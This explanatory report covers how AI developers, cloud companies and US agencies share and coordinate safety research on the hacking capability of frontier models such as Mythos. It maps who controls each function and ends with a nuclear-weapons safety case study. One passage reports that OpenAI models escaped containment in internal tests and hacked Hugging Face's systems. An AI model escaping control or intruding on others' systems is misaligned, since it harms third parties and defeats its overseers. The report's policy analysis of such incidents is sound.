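# Coordinating safety research on a hazardous capability that several laboratories and agencies share

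## What it means for several bodies to own one hazardous capability

A hazardous capability is something a technology can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as finding flaws in software or helping someone make a pathogen. Several organisations often control parts of the same capability. One company builds the technology, another runs it for customers, a government agency tests it, and other people deal with the damage if something goes wrong. Coordinating safety research among them means agreeing on who studies the danger, who hears the results and who must act on them. Biologists, nuclear engineers, airlines and computer-security teams have worked on this problem for decades. In 2025 and 2026 it became pressing for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

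Several companies and agencies have a part in handling the hacking capability of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) announced on April 7, 2026 that its model had found thousands of severe software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic held the model back from the public but let a limited group of organisations use it to secure their own code through Project Glasswing. They could reach it through Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to R&D World. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing unit in the US Commerce Department, seems to have run its own tests days before the department blocked Mythos and a sister model, Fable, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Under an executive order of June 2, 2026, the director of the National Security Agency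 (NSA) both sets the classified standard for dangerous hacking skill and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this double role. Operators whose systems run on the flawed software are also involved, and banks and utility companies were alarmed within a month of the announcement, as Gold (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*.

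The capability is *co-owned*, meaning that several bodies each control part of it and none can make it safe alone. "Owned" here refers to control, not legal title. Anthropic can restrict its model, Mythos, but it cannot repair a bank's servers, which the bank can do only after someone has found the flaw and written a fix. Amazon can close a customer's account but cannot retrain Mythos. CAISI can measure what the model does, but no one in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to act on its findings.

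Work on Mythos is also *dual-use research*, meaning that its results can be used both to protect and to harm. A list of unrepaired flaws shows defenders what to fix, but it also shows attackers what to target. Chemistry has the same problem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI. One of Scale's researchers gave the example of protein synthesis, which can yield a good material or a bad one. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models and found that they mostly answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dual-use.

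A *safety finding* is any result that bears on whether a capability is dangerous or whether a safeguard works, such as a test score, a phrasing that gets a model to drop its refusals, or a near miss (an event that could have done harm but didn't). By June 2026, about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations to the project, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each flaw is a safety finding because it is evidence of what the model can do, and the software's maintainers also have to fix it.

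Even when several bodies own a capability, each risk should have a single *risk owner*, the body that must act on that risk, has the power to do so, and answers for the outcome. Suppose a criminal steals a Glasswing participant's password and uses Mythos through Amazon's cloud. Amazon can see the account and Anthropic knows the model, so each may wait for the other to cut off access unless they have agreed in advance which of them will do it.

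### The main bodies

- Anthropic trains the Claude models, including Mythos and Fable.
- OpenAI trains the GPT models behind ChatGPT.
- Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, trains the Gemini models; Google's cloud business also hosts competitors' models.
- Microsoft and Amazon train models of their own and host other companies' models on their clouds.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, trains its own frontier models.
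- xAI is Elon Musk's AI company.
- The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is the industry non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange safety information.
- CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is its parent). Since the autumn its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).
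- The NSA, the US agency for intercepting and protecting communications, handles the classified side of cyber testing.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps American operators of critical infrastructure defend their networks. With CAISI and the NSA it wrote voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* summarises.
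- Two White House officials, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios, have a say over CAISI. In October 2026 President Trump gave a third official, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, the job of coordinating federal AI work.
- The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar testing to CAISI, with six to eight times the budget by press estimates. It too lacks direct regulatory powers.
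- The Standards Authority for Frontier AI does not exist yet. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Their model is FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, as Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted.

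### Why well-meaning bodies still fail to coordinate

Even if every body on that list sincerely wants the capability to be safe, they can still fail, because the one that pays for a safety finding is not the one that gains most from it. Economists call something a public good when people benefit from it whether or not they helped to pay for it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, makes this argument about robustness, the capacity of institutions to keep working when prevention fails. Everybody benefits from robustness, but those who provide it must slow their development, narrow their releases or pay for capacity that stands idle, so each party is tempted to leave the work to others.

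The argument also applies to safety findings, except that a developer can keep a finding to itself, so others benefit only if it decides to share. When a developer has already done the work of discovering how to defeat a safeguard, telling its rivals takes more staff time and legal review, gives them a hint about how its own model works, and may lead to embarrassing headlines. Most of the benefit goes to the rivals and their customers.

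In an invented example, six developers each hold one safety finding. A developer that shares its finding loses 3 points, and each of the other five gains 1 point. The sharer gains nothing because it already knows the finding. If *n* of the other developers share, a developer therefore gets *n* − 3 by sharing and *n* by withholding.

| Other developers who share | Payoff from sharing | Payoff from withholding |
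| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 |

Each developer ends with 2 points if all six share and 0 if none do. But in every row, a developer gets 3 more points by withholding than by sharing, and one that shares alone loses 3. Six sensible developers who decide separately will therefore all withhold, and all will be worse off than if they had all shared.

Making sharing easier helps less than one might expect. If the burden of sharing falls from 3 points to half a point, a developer that shares alone still loses half a point, although goodwill may now make up the difference. To reverse the incentive, the sharer has to get something back, and this does happen. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that in April 2026 the three companies were using the FMF to exchange information about Chinese competitors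 who train cheap imitations on the outputs of American models. An imitation of Google's model can take customers from OpenAI as well, so OpenAI protects its own revenue when it warns Google. In the example, a return of 4 points to the sharer would make sharing worthwhile even for a developer acting alone. Findings about pathogens or hacking seldom bring the sharer a return like that.

Repetition can also help, because the same developers deal with one another year after year and each could share only as long as the rest do. A developer that withholds then gains 3 points once (5 instead of 2) but loses 2 in every later round, so it is behind after two later rounds. This works only if the others notice the withholding, and from outside, a developer that has found a way around its safeguards and not disclosed it looks exactly like one that has found nothing. Mengesha therefore says that a full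 solution would need institutions able to verify commitments and enforce reciprocity, but argues that weaker arrangements are still worth having if they improve on no coordination.

Some sharing does take place, so the example is too pessimistic as a forecast. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reports that FMF members signed a voluntary exchange agreement in March 2025, and that its first year led to concrete safety and security improvements at member firms. However, the FMF does not describe the improvements, and it is assessing its own programme.

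Rivalry and uncertainty are obstacles too, alongside costs and benefits. Rivalry gives companies a reason to move fast and to keep competitors and regulators uncertain, and it gives governments a reason to hide what their countries' models can do. Uncertainty about the danger makes people less willing to contribute to a common defence. Mengesha cites experiments with climate games in which cooperation collapsed once players no longer knew the threshold for catastrophe, even though they understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate.

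Secrecy hinders coordination even where nobody is competing. In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. There may have been good security reasons, but outside researchers and operators lost a public source of information.

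The same episode shows how unclear mandates do harm. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page still puts the unit in charge of unclassified evaluations of national-security risks, including cybersecurity, while the NSA handles the classified ones. Two agencies can therefore test the same skill in the same model, and one may be unable to share its findings with the other's audience. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that by October the administration was planning to move three CAISI officials to the White House, and that a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

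Finally, each body may assume that another will act. Direct evidence of this in frontier AI is thin, since inaction leaves few traces. The closest evidence comes from a May 2026 NIST workshop on AI incidents, with more than 400 participants from government, industry and elsewhere. Participants stressed that responders need clear responsibilities across vendors and partners, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The workshop also identified a need for stronger contract terms on who notifies whom, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Both findings suggest that participants did not always know who would act.

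### Sharing, reporting and responding

Bodies that want to coordinate often confuse three activities, which the FMF distinguished in its brief of May 12, 2026. *Information sharing* is the ongoing, usually voluntary exchange of safety findings in several directions. *Incident reporting* is notifying a designated authority when a defined event occurs, usually because the law requires it. *Incident response* is containing and repairing an incident once someone knows about it.

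| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Several directions | One way, usually from industry to an authority | Depends on context |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
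| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has not quite settled the table entry for response. Its slides at the NIST workshop two days later show response running in two or more directions. Either version fits, since response starts inside one company and may draw in outside lawyers, forensic specialists and government agencies.

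One event can call for response, reporting and sharing. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of containment during internal tests and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* noted. The two companies have to respond to such an event by shutting down the intrusion. Notifying a government agency is reporting, and telling other developers how the models got out, so that they can check their own test environments, is sharing.

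Mixing these up causes several problems. If whatever a developer tells its peers can trigger a legal duty to report, its lawyers will advise it to tell them less. If the law defines a reportable incident too broadly, the authority gets so many notices that it may miss the serious ones, and near misses that people would have discussed freely become compliance matters. Requiring a finished investigation by a short deadline produces unreliable reports. And a government that has made reporting compulsory may believe it is prepared when it can only receive reports. The FMF argues that it also needs staff who can act on them.

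The FMF's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, so its advice to keep reporting duties narrow also suits them. A regulator could accept the three-way distinction and still set a lower threshold for reportable incidents than the FMF would like.

### The tasks in order

Someone who has to make such bodies work together, or judge whether they do, faces eight tasks. Each depends on the ones before it.

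1. Map which body controls which part of the capability.
2. Name one owner for each risk, with the power to act on it.
3. Decide which findings to share, and with whom, given that some could help an attacker.
4. Make the exchange lawful, so that competition law, secrecy rules and fear of liability do not stop it.
5. Choose a channel for routine sharing.
6. Run safety tests and research together where no single body has the model, the expertise and the clearance.
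7. Arrange how each body tells the others when something goes wrong.
8. Check whether findings reach people who can act on them, and whether those people do.

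## Mapping which body controls which part of the capability

A map of control is a table with one row for each task in managing a hazardous capability. For an AI capability, seven rows are usually enough: building the model, hosting it, testing it, classifying it (deciding whether it is dangerous enough to need special handling), granting access to it, patching what it can break, and responding when it does harm. Each row has two entries. The first names the body with the legal power to do the task or make someone else do it. The second names the body with the technical ability to do it, meaning the staff, the equipment and access to the model.

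The work goes in four steps:

1. Write into each cell only what a law, an order, a contract or past conduct supports, and date the entry.
2. Ask whose refusal would stop the work. A body that others merely have to consult stays out of the legal column.
3. Search for powers in laws that never mention AI, such as export law and the rules for government purchasing.
4. Mark the empty cells, the cells with more than one name, and the rows in which the two columns differ.

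An empty cell means nobody can act. If a cell names two bodies, each may wait for the other, or they may give contradictory instructions. If the columns name different bodies, the people who understand the danger have to persuade the people who can act on it.

### American cyber capability in late 2026

For the hacking skill of frontier models in the United States, the map looks roughly like this:

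| Function | Legal power | Technical ability | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build | Developers, without a licence | Developers | None |
| Host | Developers and cloud companies, by contract | Developers and cloud companies | Two names |
| Test | No federal agency can demand a model in advance | Developers, CAISI, NSA | Empty legal cell, several testers |
| Classify | NSA director | NSA and CAISI | Columns differ |
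| Grant access | Developers; the Commerce Department, through export controls | Developers and cloud companies | Two names, columns differ |
| Patch | Software makers and operators; CISA for civilian federal agencies | Software makers and operators, with flaw-finders such as the Glasswing partners | Several names |
| Respond | Each company for its own systems; CISA for civilian federal ones | Developers, cloud companies, operators | Nobody in overall charge |

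Most of the government's entries go back to Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 (text reproduced in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning secret tests of how well a model can hack. They also had to find the threshold above which a model counts as a *covered frontier model*. The NSA director makes the final decision, though the order's phrase "such a determination" leaves it unclear whether that decision is about the general threshold or about a particular model.

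While designing the process, the three agencies had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department, through NIST. For the determination, the NSA director consults the cyber director, the science adviser, CISA and the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. This second list leaves out the Commerce Department, and the order doesn't mention CAISI at all.

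Under the order, developers may voluntarily give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the shorter 30-day period a game changer because developers could fit the review around their other preparations for a release. He also wrote that the framework covers only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). That limit is his interpretation, as the order leaves the threshold to the classified process.

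The order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*). The choice matters commercially because a partner can repair its software weeks before its competitors know what the model can do. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use the selection against companies it is quarrelling with (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*).

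For patching, the order had the Treasury form a clearinghouse with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms them and sets priorities for repair. Participation is voluntary, and the order doesn't let the Treasury make a company install a patch. CISA can issue binding directives, but only to civilian federal agencies.

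### CAISI has ability without authority

CAISI belongs only in the technical column, because its agreements with developers are voluntary and the Commerce Department can reshape it at will. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and changed its purpose at the start of Trump's second term.

Events in spring 2026 showed how little protection this gave CAISI. In April, the White House asked its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. On May 5, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before public release, as Washington Examiner reported in *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Within a week, the announcement was gone from the Commerce Department's website, and Reuters could get no explanation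 for its article *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In June, it emerged that White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished the executive order.

In the same month, the White House published a national-security memo with a section on AI threats. It named security officials but not CAISI. CAISI's defenders included the companies it tests, such as OpenAI, which talked to administration officials about preserving CAISI's power. This is some evidence that developers value the unit's work, although they may also prefer a tester that cannot give them orders.

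CAISI is limited by its small budget. It also depends on developers to provide the models and on officials above it to decide whether anyone may read the results. Someone who relies on CAISI's findings should therefore ask for written permission to test the models and to share the results before the tests begin.

### The export controls of June 2026

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). The order does not mention these controls, which legally limit what technology may go to foreigners. Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew the models for all users, presumably because a public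 service can hardly check everyone's nationality. The models came back on July 1, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

The Commerce Department had the strongest power in the table, though a map based on the June order alone would have listed it as a body to consult. It also houses CAISI, so, unusually, one department had both the legal power and the technical ability.

On June 26 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The company said the government had requested this and that it had told the government who the partners were. PYMNTS went further, reporting that the administration had approved the partners. On July 8 OpenAI got permission for a broad launch.

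The order expressly rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licences for new models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that a licensing system exists anyway, because a developer that has watched the government pull a rival's product cannot treat the next request as optional. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same view. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and blamed a failure to hire experts beforehand.

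Two cases within a month are weak evidence of a permanent system, and OpenAI waited only twelve days. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. For the map, though, the legal label matters less than the question in step 2. In June 2026 the White House's refusal would have stopped a release, so the White House needs an entry in the access row, with a note that its power there is informal.

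### How the government carried out the order after August

The framework for early access is a seven-page document dated July 31, 2026. The White House did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The article did report one clause, under which nothing in the framework restricts open models, which anyone can download and run, once a developer has released them. The text was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

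The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and then sued four federal bodies. In September it narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms on which companies join the clearinghouse, the identity of the trusted partners and the legal authority for these arrangements. On October 30 the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government cited exemptions for the framework itself that cover classified material, information that other laws keep secret and internal deliberations. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal, which became public in November, came despite a September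 agreement between the two sides.

The White House has a case for some secrecy. A spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* said that the tests may contain classified information, and that even unclassified documents need not go to everyone. Details of a hacking test could help an attacker, or help a developer train its model to pass. An attacker would seem to gain much less from knowing which official decides, or how a hospital applies to become a partner. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the detailed tests classified while publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the review applies to them. Publishing that screen would reduce security only slightly. People outside the process currently cannot fill in the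 most important parts of the map, including which models the review covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments.

Some traces of the framework appear in product announcements. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, it limited the model to a group of American organisations and said it was working with the government to widen access. A senior US official said the policy for every new frontier model is American testing before any sharing with allies, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek report that relays Politico.

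In July, the White House (2026) launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, backed by the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon, and said it had already begun collecting and ranking software flaws. It runs on the government's "existing authorities and resources", so the launch brought no new legal power. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) noted that it was unclear at launch how companies would join or how the government would protect the information they shared. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the official promises were overblown but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first.

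Gold Eagle also gave the Treasury two duties that are in tension. American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* reports that the department had promised banks it would keep the results of scans of their systems private and away from regulators, while Gold Eagle is supposed to share findings across government. A double entry in the map usually means that two bodies share a cell, but this one records two roles for the Treasury. A bank's lawyer will want to know which role the Treasury is playing before the bank sends anything. The bank also has alternatives, because states and private companies started their own vulnerability-sharing schemes, as *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) describes.

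In November, patches for flaws that AI had found set off outages at banks, airlines, federal agencies and technology companies. The White House then replaced Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director who had carried out the June order, with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. It is unknown whether any of those patches passed through Gold Eagle. Still, the outages point to a gap in the map. Many bodies can find flaws or write fixes, but nobody has the power to set how quickly thousands of operators install the fixes.

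Later that month the White House announced that it would move its cyber teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council and fold the cyber director's office into the new structure. EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* gives no completion date. CISA had added more than 200 people and expected over 400 more, yet senators were questioning the nominee to lead it about proposed cuts to its budget and staff. A map of these bodies goes out of date within months, so each entry needs a date and should name a post rather than its holder.

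### Models that never leave the company

The 30 days of early access are the 30 days before a release, so a developer that uses a model only internally never triggers them. The developer may ask the government whether a model still in development would count as covered, but it is not required to.

This gap grew more important over the autumn. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Doing so would keep a model away from criminals, but also out of the only federal process for examining dangerous models, and the more dangerous the model, the more likely its developer is to keep it internal. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and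 the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which began in internal tests, supports this.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on controls during training as well as deployment. Each company promises to have an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive their reports. But the accord sets up no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The government learns of the findings only if the company chooses to share them.

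In a statement published by the Institute for Law & AI, the institute's Mackenzie Arnold called voluntary reports insufficient and asked for greater visibility into internal deployments. Until a law provides that visibility, an accurate map will show an empty cell for internal models in the test row.

### Biology lacks the channels that cyber has

The June order's benchmarks measure cyber capability, so a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would not be a covered frontier model if it hacked no better than its predecessors. Gold Eagle collects software flaws, and the order sets up no counterpart for biological findings.

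CAISI does study biological risks, and the September accord asks companies to monitor them. If a CAISI tester finds that a new model gives dangerous help with a virus, the tester can tell the developer, but no official is responsible for designating the model, no agreed period of government access begins, and no clearinghouse passes the finding to those who could prepare. The patch row is also harder to fill. A software maker can send out a fix within days, but the nearest biological equivalents are vaccines, drugs and checks on orders of synthetic DNA, all handled by bodies that have no part in AI testing. Oversight of biological research is also split between several agencies.

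The imbalance may exist because the order was a response to Mythos, whose most striking skill was hacking. Anyone who maps a second capability should start with a blank table, because a filled cell for cyber is not evidence that the same cell is filled for biology.

### A test partner and a supply-chain risk

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk shortly before the company announced Mythos Preview in April. The label bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and Anthropic sued to overturn it. According to the Center for American Progress, the dispute had begun by February and grew out of negotiations over a contract for AI on classified systems. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

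CAISI, meanwhile, maintained a working relationship with Anthropic that began under the Biden administration. The two positions are compatible in principle, because a government can decline to depend on a supplier and still want to know how dangerous the supplier's product is.

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the June order calls for Anthropic to open its most capable models to an agency of the department it is fighting in court. That gives the company's lawyers a reason to limit what its engineers tell the NSA's testers. The label may also hinder patching, because a defence contractor whose software runs in hospitals and power stations has reason to avoid Mythos, even though the model might find that software's flaws before an attacker does.

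### Britain and the European Union

Responsibilities are simpler to map in the United Kingdom, which has put its technical ability in one body, the AI Security Institute, founded in 2023. The institute does the government's testing but depends on developers, most of them American, to provide their models voluntarily, so another government can interrupt the supply. The office of the US cyber director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them, according to enikos.gr. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

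The European Union has more legal authority. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from developers of the most capable models, evaluate the models and, as a last resort, order one off the European market. These powers took effect only in August 2026. The Commission had to negotiate for access to Mythos, and it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic the day before Trump signed his order, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reported. The EU's rules also apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, so models used only internally largely fall outside the rules there too.

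### One lead agency or several

Responsibility in the United States is split among agencies, and an obvious remedy is to put one in charge. In June alone, one part of the Commerce Department was testing Anthropic's models, the department was blocking them, and the Pentagon was defending its ban on the company. With a single lead agency, developers and Congress would both know where to take their questions.

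The spread of expertise is an argument against merging the agencies. The NSA knows how foreign attackers work and can handle secrets. CAISI can work with outside researchers and can publish when the White House allows it. The Treasury knows banks, and CISA knows water and power companies. A merged agency would probably adopt the habits of its most secretive part. Analysts told Hindustan Times that findings were unlikely to keep reaching the public if security agencies gained more control over testing. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, since an agency that intercepts communications can use the flaws that defenders want to repair.

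A single lead would concentrate political power too. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who, before an election, names one party's national committee a trusted partner and refuses the other party's. Having several agencies under the same president is a weak safeguard against such abuse, and the events of June suggest that the White House can steer all of them when it wants to. Published criteria and court review would protect better than another agency.

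So far the administration has responded by appointing coordinators. In October Trump chose Clayton, the intelligence director, to lead a Super Intelligence Force with leaders from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. The force has 120 days to report on the risks and the federal role, and its charter includes recommending better ways to respond under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. A coordinator without new powers can get agencies to talk to one another but cannot order a developer to hand over an internal model or a bank to install a patch.

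The better arrangement differs from row to row. Testing benefits from several bodies, because a second tester can catch what the first one missed. Classification needs one official who decides and others who must be consulted, and the June order comes close to that but leaves out CAISI. For response, where minutes matter, the worst arrangement is several bodies with partial powers and nobody in charge.

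## Naming one owner for each risk

Where the map of control shows several names in one cell, the remedy is to choose one risk owner and write down its name before anything goes wrong. The name is only a label, though, unless the body behind it passes four tests:

- It knows of the risk. Somebody has a duty to send it new findings, and its staff have the training and clearance to understand them.
- It can act. It can switch off, withdraw, repair or forbid something without another body's consent.
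- It has the money. The work has its own budget and people, so a more urgent project can't quietly absorb them.
- It answers for the result. Someone can overrule, dismiss, fine or sue it for doing nothing.

A body that passes only some of these tests is easy to mistake for an owner. CAISI may know of a danger that it can't stop, and a cloud company that could close an account in minutes may never learn of a reason to do so.

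Ownership of risks is often vague inside the companies too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviews twelve AI companies' published policies for managing catastrophic risks. Only Microsoft explicitly designated risk owners, delegating the authority to specified types of senior executive. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer who approved training and deployment decisions, but its policy did not make clear whether the officer owned all AI risks or advised the people who did.

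It helps to define each risk narrowly. One person at a cloud company can own the risk that a stranger uses a stolen account to reach a restricted model, but no single body could own "dangerous hacking".

### Four rules for choosing the owner

Organisations tend to pick an owner by one of four rules.

| Rule: the owner is whoever... | What speaks for it | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| funds the work | A funder can set conditions before the work starts and stop paying if someone breaks them | It has no hold over work that someone else pays for |
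| possesses the hazard | The possessor can act fastest and sees daily how people use the thing | Caution costs it sales or readiness, and it may end up judging itself |
| has the expertise | Experts understand the danger first | They often can't give orders, and may have designed the faulty thing themselves |
| would bear the harm | Potential victims have the strongest motive to act | They seldom have access to the hazard, and may be millions of unorganised people |

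For most risks, the best starting point is to assign ownership to whoever holds the capability, because they can act without waiting for permission. For example, Anthropic can switch off Mythos, while a bank that fears an attack can only ask Anthropic to do so. The drawback is that the holder has too little incentive to be careful, because it pays for precautions while much of the harm falls on others. Liability law can strengthen that incentive by making the holder compensate victims, but it works badly for catastrophes, where the damage could exceed everything a company owns.

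Expertise is the obvious alternative to possession as a basis for choosing a risk's owner, and the long record of American nuclear weapons shows what can happen when one body has the expertise and another has the weapons.

### Sandia's warning about the bombs on alert

Civilians designed and built these weapons, first under the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and later under the Energy Department. The armed forces held and deployed them. Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico worked for the civilian side and designed parts including the electrical systems that arm a bomb.

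By the end of 1973 Bob Peurifoy, the new director of weapon development at Sandia National Laboratories, had concluded that many of the bombs carried by aircraft were a serious safety risk. Their designers had expected long storage in bunkers and short trips between them, but from the early 1960s the military kept loaded aircraft on alert. Sandia's *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* (1985) reproduces a letter in which Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, explained that in a crash or fire, charred plastic or melted solder could carry current around the safety switches.

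Sandia had already developed a remedy. Two switches, called strong links, isolate the firing system. One closes only on a coded signal from the operator, and the other only on motion that matches a proper flight. A third part, the weak link, fails in a fire before the strong links can, and the bomb can't detonate normally without it. Tests gave confidence that a single strong link would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. Two independent strong links would then both fail in fewer than one accident in a million, the limit the Pentagon had set in 1968.

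Sandia's own management resisted first. In February 1974, two vice presidents argued that refitting old bombs would suggest Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would replace them anyway, and that research was a better use of the money. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) reports that this view prevailed. In April, Fowler and Peurifoy briefed Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the AEC's military division, but he did not take up the proposal.

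Fowler therefore put the warning on record on November 15, 1974. He asked the government to retire or refit seven types of weapon and replace four more over the next decade. Until then, he wanted the Secretary of Defense to hear about the danger and bombs to be on alert only where national security absolutely required it.

The agencies then mostly studied the problem. Graves and Don Cotter, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee on nuclear weapons, visited Sandia, looked at burned and crushed weapon parts, and were reportedly angry. The two agencies reviewed the whole stockpile in 1975 and 1976. In September 1978 the Energy Department sent the Pentagon a plan for modernising it. The following March, the Pentagon endorsed the aim but preferred to wait for new weapons, and would consider refits only if they didn't interfere with building them. It accepted two of the refit programmes,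 asked for more study of ten other weapon systems and wanted to leave out another 17.

The military could argue that an alert force has to take off before an enemy's missiles arrive, and that official policy was maximum safety "consistent with operational requirements". No American weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion either, but that was partly luck. In September 1980 a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire on the ground in North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons.

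In 1985 a presidential task group under William Clark, a former national security adviser, found it "distressing" that modifications had begun only in 1984, eleven years after engineers had found a way to make them. On the group's recommendation, Congress created a Nuclear Weapons Council to consider safety questions. The Pentagon got two of the three seats. The third was meant for an Energy Department official, but for more than three years that official's post was either vacant or held by someone in an acting capacity.

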